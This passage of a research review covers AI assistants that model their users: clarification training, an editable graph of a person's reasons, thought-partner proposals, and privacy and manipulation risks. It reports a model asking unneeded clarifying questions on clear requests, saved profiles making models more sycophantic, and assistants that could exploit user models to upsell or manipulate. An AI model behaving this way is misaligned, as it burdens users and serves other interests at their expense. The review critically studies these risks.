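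Wu and colleagues trained a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters and tested it on writing documents, programming and mathematics. Its task results were 18.5 per cent better on average than those of the comparison models, and language models rated it 46.3 per cent higher for interactivity. The higher rating is partly expected because the training rewarded a similar rating. A trial in which 201 people used the models to write documents provides stronger evidence. They were 17.6 per cent more satisfied with the trained model and spent 10.4 per cent less time.

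The trained model also asked some unnecessary questions. In a separate test of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions and about 28 per cent of the clear ones, compared with 16 per cent and about 10 per cent for the original Llama. Someone whose requests are mostly clear might find the trained model more annoying, even if it understood the ambiguous ones better.

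### An editable graph of a person's reasons

The answer to one question may not reveal how a person's preferences depend on each other. A traveller might say she usually wants a cheap hotel but would pay more for one with verified reviews. If an assistant saved "cheap" and "verified reviews" as separate preferences, it would lose the connection between them. *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that displays such connections as a graph.

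The software picks out a person's beliefs, preferences, constraints and factual claims from the conversation, and a language model suggests links between them. Each link shows that one item enables, limits or determines another. For example, the size of a group may determine the type of accommodation, which affects the budget. The person can change any item or link in the resulting graph, and the assistant uses the corrected version when it replies. The assistant's own suggestions become part of the person's recorded reasoning only after she confirms them.

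To avoid too many interruptions, the software asks at most one clarifying question per turn. It gives each uncertain pattern of links a score:

importance = a · uncertainty + b · centrality + c · (1 − evidence) + d · risk

The weights a to d are fixed. Centrality is how much of the graph depends on the pattern, and risk is the danger of carrying it over wrongly to another task. The software asks about the pattern with the highest score if that score passes a set threshold.

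Twelve experienced users, aged 21 to 28, worked on two planning tasks with the graph and two with an ordinary chat window, both based on GPT-5.3. The tasks covered trips, fitness and study, and the researchers added conflicting constraints partway through each one. On a questionnaire about how well the system supported their reasoning, participants gave the graph an average of 5.80 out of 7 and the chat window 3.34. One participant resolved a conflict by changing a link from "constraint" to "support", without explaining the whole plan again.

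The questionnaire favoured the graph, however, because it asked about things the graph was designed to provide, such as seeing how ideas depended on each other. The two systems did not differ significantly on a standard usability questionnaire, although Wang and colleagues claim in their discussion that usability rose. Participants also found the graph more mentally demanding. The researchers did not measure whether the plans were better or how accurately the software recorded people's reasoning, so the study shows that experienced users valued the graph but not that it helped them plan.

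Some participants rarely edited the graph and mainly looked at it to check what the assistant had understood. In that respect, the graph resembles the dashboard by Chen and colleagues, but it shows a person's reasons instead of traits such as age and gender.

### Thought partners

*Building machines that learn and think with people* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues for building AI systems, called *thought partners*, around explicit models of how people think. A thought partner would understand the person's goals, false beliefs and limits, behave in ways the person can understand, and have an accurate picture of the world that both can work from. Collins and colleagues doubt that training on more text and human feedback will reliably produce all these abilities, so they propose using theories from cognitive science to design them into the system.

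WatChat is a prototype that explains surprising results in computer programs. Suppose a programmer sorts the numbers 9, 10 and 1, gets 1, 10, 9, and asks why. A system like WatChat would consider which false beliefs could have led her to ask, and use Bayes' rule to find the most likely one.

She probably thought the program compared the values as numbers. The system would therefore explain that the program compared them as text, in which "10" comes before "9" because "1" comes before "9". It could skip explaining what sorting is. This improves understanding on both sides, since the system works out what she believes in order to correct her mental model of the program.

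Another prototype, CLIPS, infers people's goals from their actions and words. For example, if a cook asks someone to prepare the vegetables while he kneads the dough, he may be making pizza, and a helper who realizes this might also get the cheese. CLIPS uses a language model to estimate how likely the cook would be to say this for each possible goal, then combines the estimates using Bayes' rule.

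An explicit user model can represent uncertainty, and engineers can inspect and correct it much more easily than one spread across a network's activations. It can also allow for people's limited time and memory, which might avoid the error Liu and colleagues found, where language models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do. But while designers can anticipate many of the misunderstandings about sorting numbers, a patient may misunderstand a prescription in ways nobody has thought of. Collins and colleagues suggest that language models could help write new explicit models as they are needed. Their article is a proposal illustrated with prototypes, and they say that no system yet meets their criteria in medicine.

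In *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2026) consider what would change if people worked with an AI thought partner for months or years. Long-term collaborators develop their own vocabulary and learn what the other wants to get better at. They also care about more than finishing quickly. For example, a mentor may let a junior colleague attempt a proof that she could write faster herself, and check it in a way that doesn't embarrass him. Most current cognitive models of cooperation can't explain this behavior because they cover only a single shared task and a fixed set of things to say.

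In long partnerships, a system that people can easily predict may add little to what they could do alone, while one that makes up for their weaknesses may be hard to understand. AlphaZero is useful to grandmasters partly because its moves surprise them. With more time together, people might learn to understand a system that confuses them at first, but the article sets out a research agenda and doesn't test this.

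It also questions whether "partner" is the right word. Human partners choose to keep working together and may want to understand each other for reasons beyond the task. Calling an AI system a partner could mislead people about it, much as a human name and simulated typing seem to have led people to hand over too much work in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment.

### Privacy, effort and manipulation

Many of these proposals assume that people and language models will do better if they know more about each other. Some evidence already contradicts this. In the kitchen game, an agent that kept track of its partner's habits did not significantly improve the team's score. In the study by Jain and colleagues, saved user profiles made models more sycophantic. A more accurate model of the user helps only if the system uses it to give a better answer.

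A fuller user model also requires more private information. A hotel booking reveals where someone is staying, while a graph of her reasons might reveal that she is having treatment at a nearby hospital. Over several years, the company that runs the product would build up a long record of such reasons. The assistant could delete them after each task, but then she would have to explain herself again next time. CogInstrument asks the user to approve each pattern before reusing it, which gives her control over how the assistant uses the record but doesn't prevent the company from keeping it.

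Someone also has to keep the user model accurate. If it contains 20 items and 90 per cent are right, two are wrong, and the user doesn't know which. Checking all 20 takes 100 seconds at five seconds each, which is worth doing before booking a two-week trip but not before choosing a place for lunch. An assistant could reduce this work by recording only what might change its answer. To recommend a painkiller, for example, it would need a record of kidney disease but not of how the user votes.

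Manipulation is harder to prevent. Collins and colleagues warn in their 2024 article that models of people can also be used to mislead, surveil or manipulate them, and that a system may seem to serve its user while serving more powerful interests. For example, a travel assistant might record that a user will pay more for a hotel with verified reviews. It could use this to find her a reliable hotel, or to sell her the most expensive hotel with verified reviews. She could check that her graph recorded the preference correctly, but the graph wouldn't show how the company ranks hotels.

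Improving people's understanding of language models carries less of this risk, although it also requires some knowledge of the person. To teach someone about itself, a language model has to identify her misconceptions, but it can do that within one conversation and without her medical history or budget.
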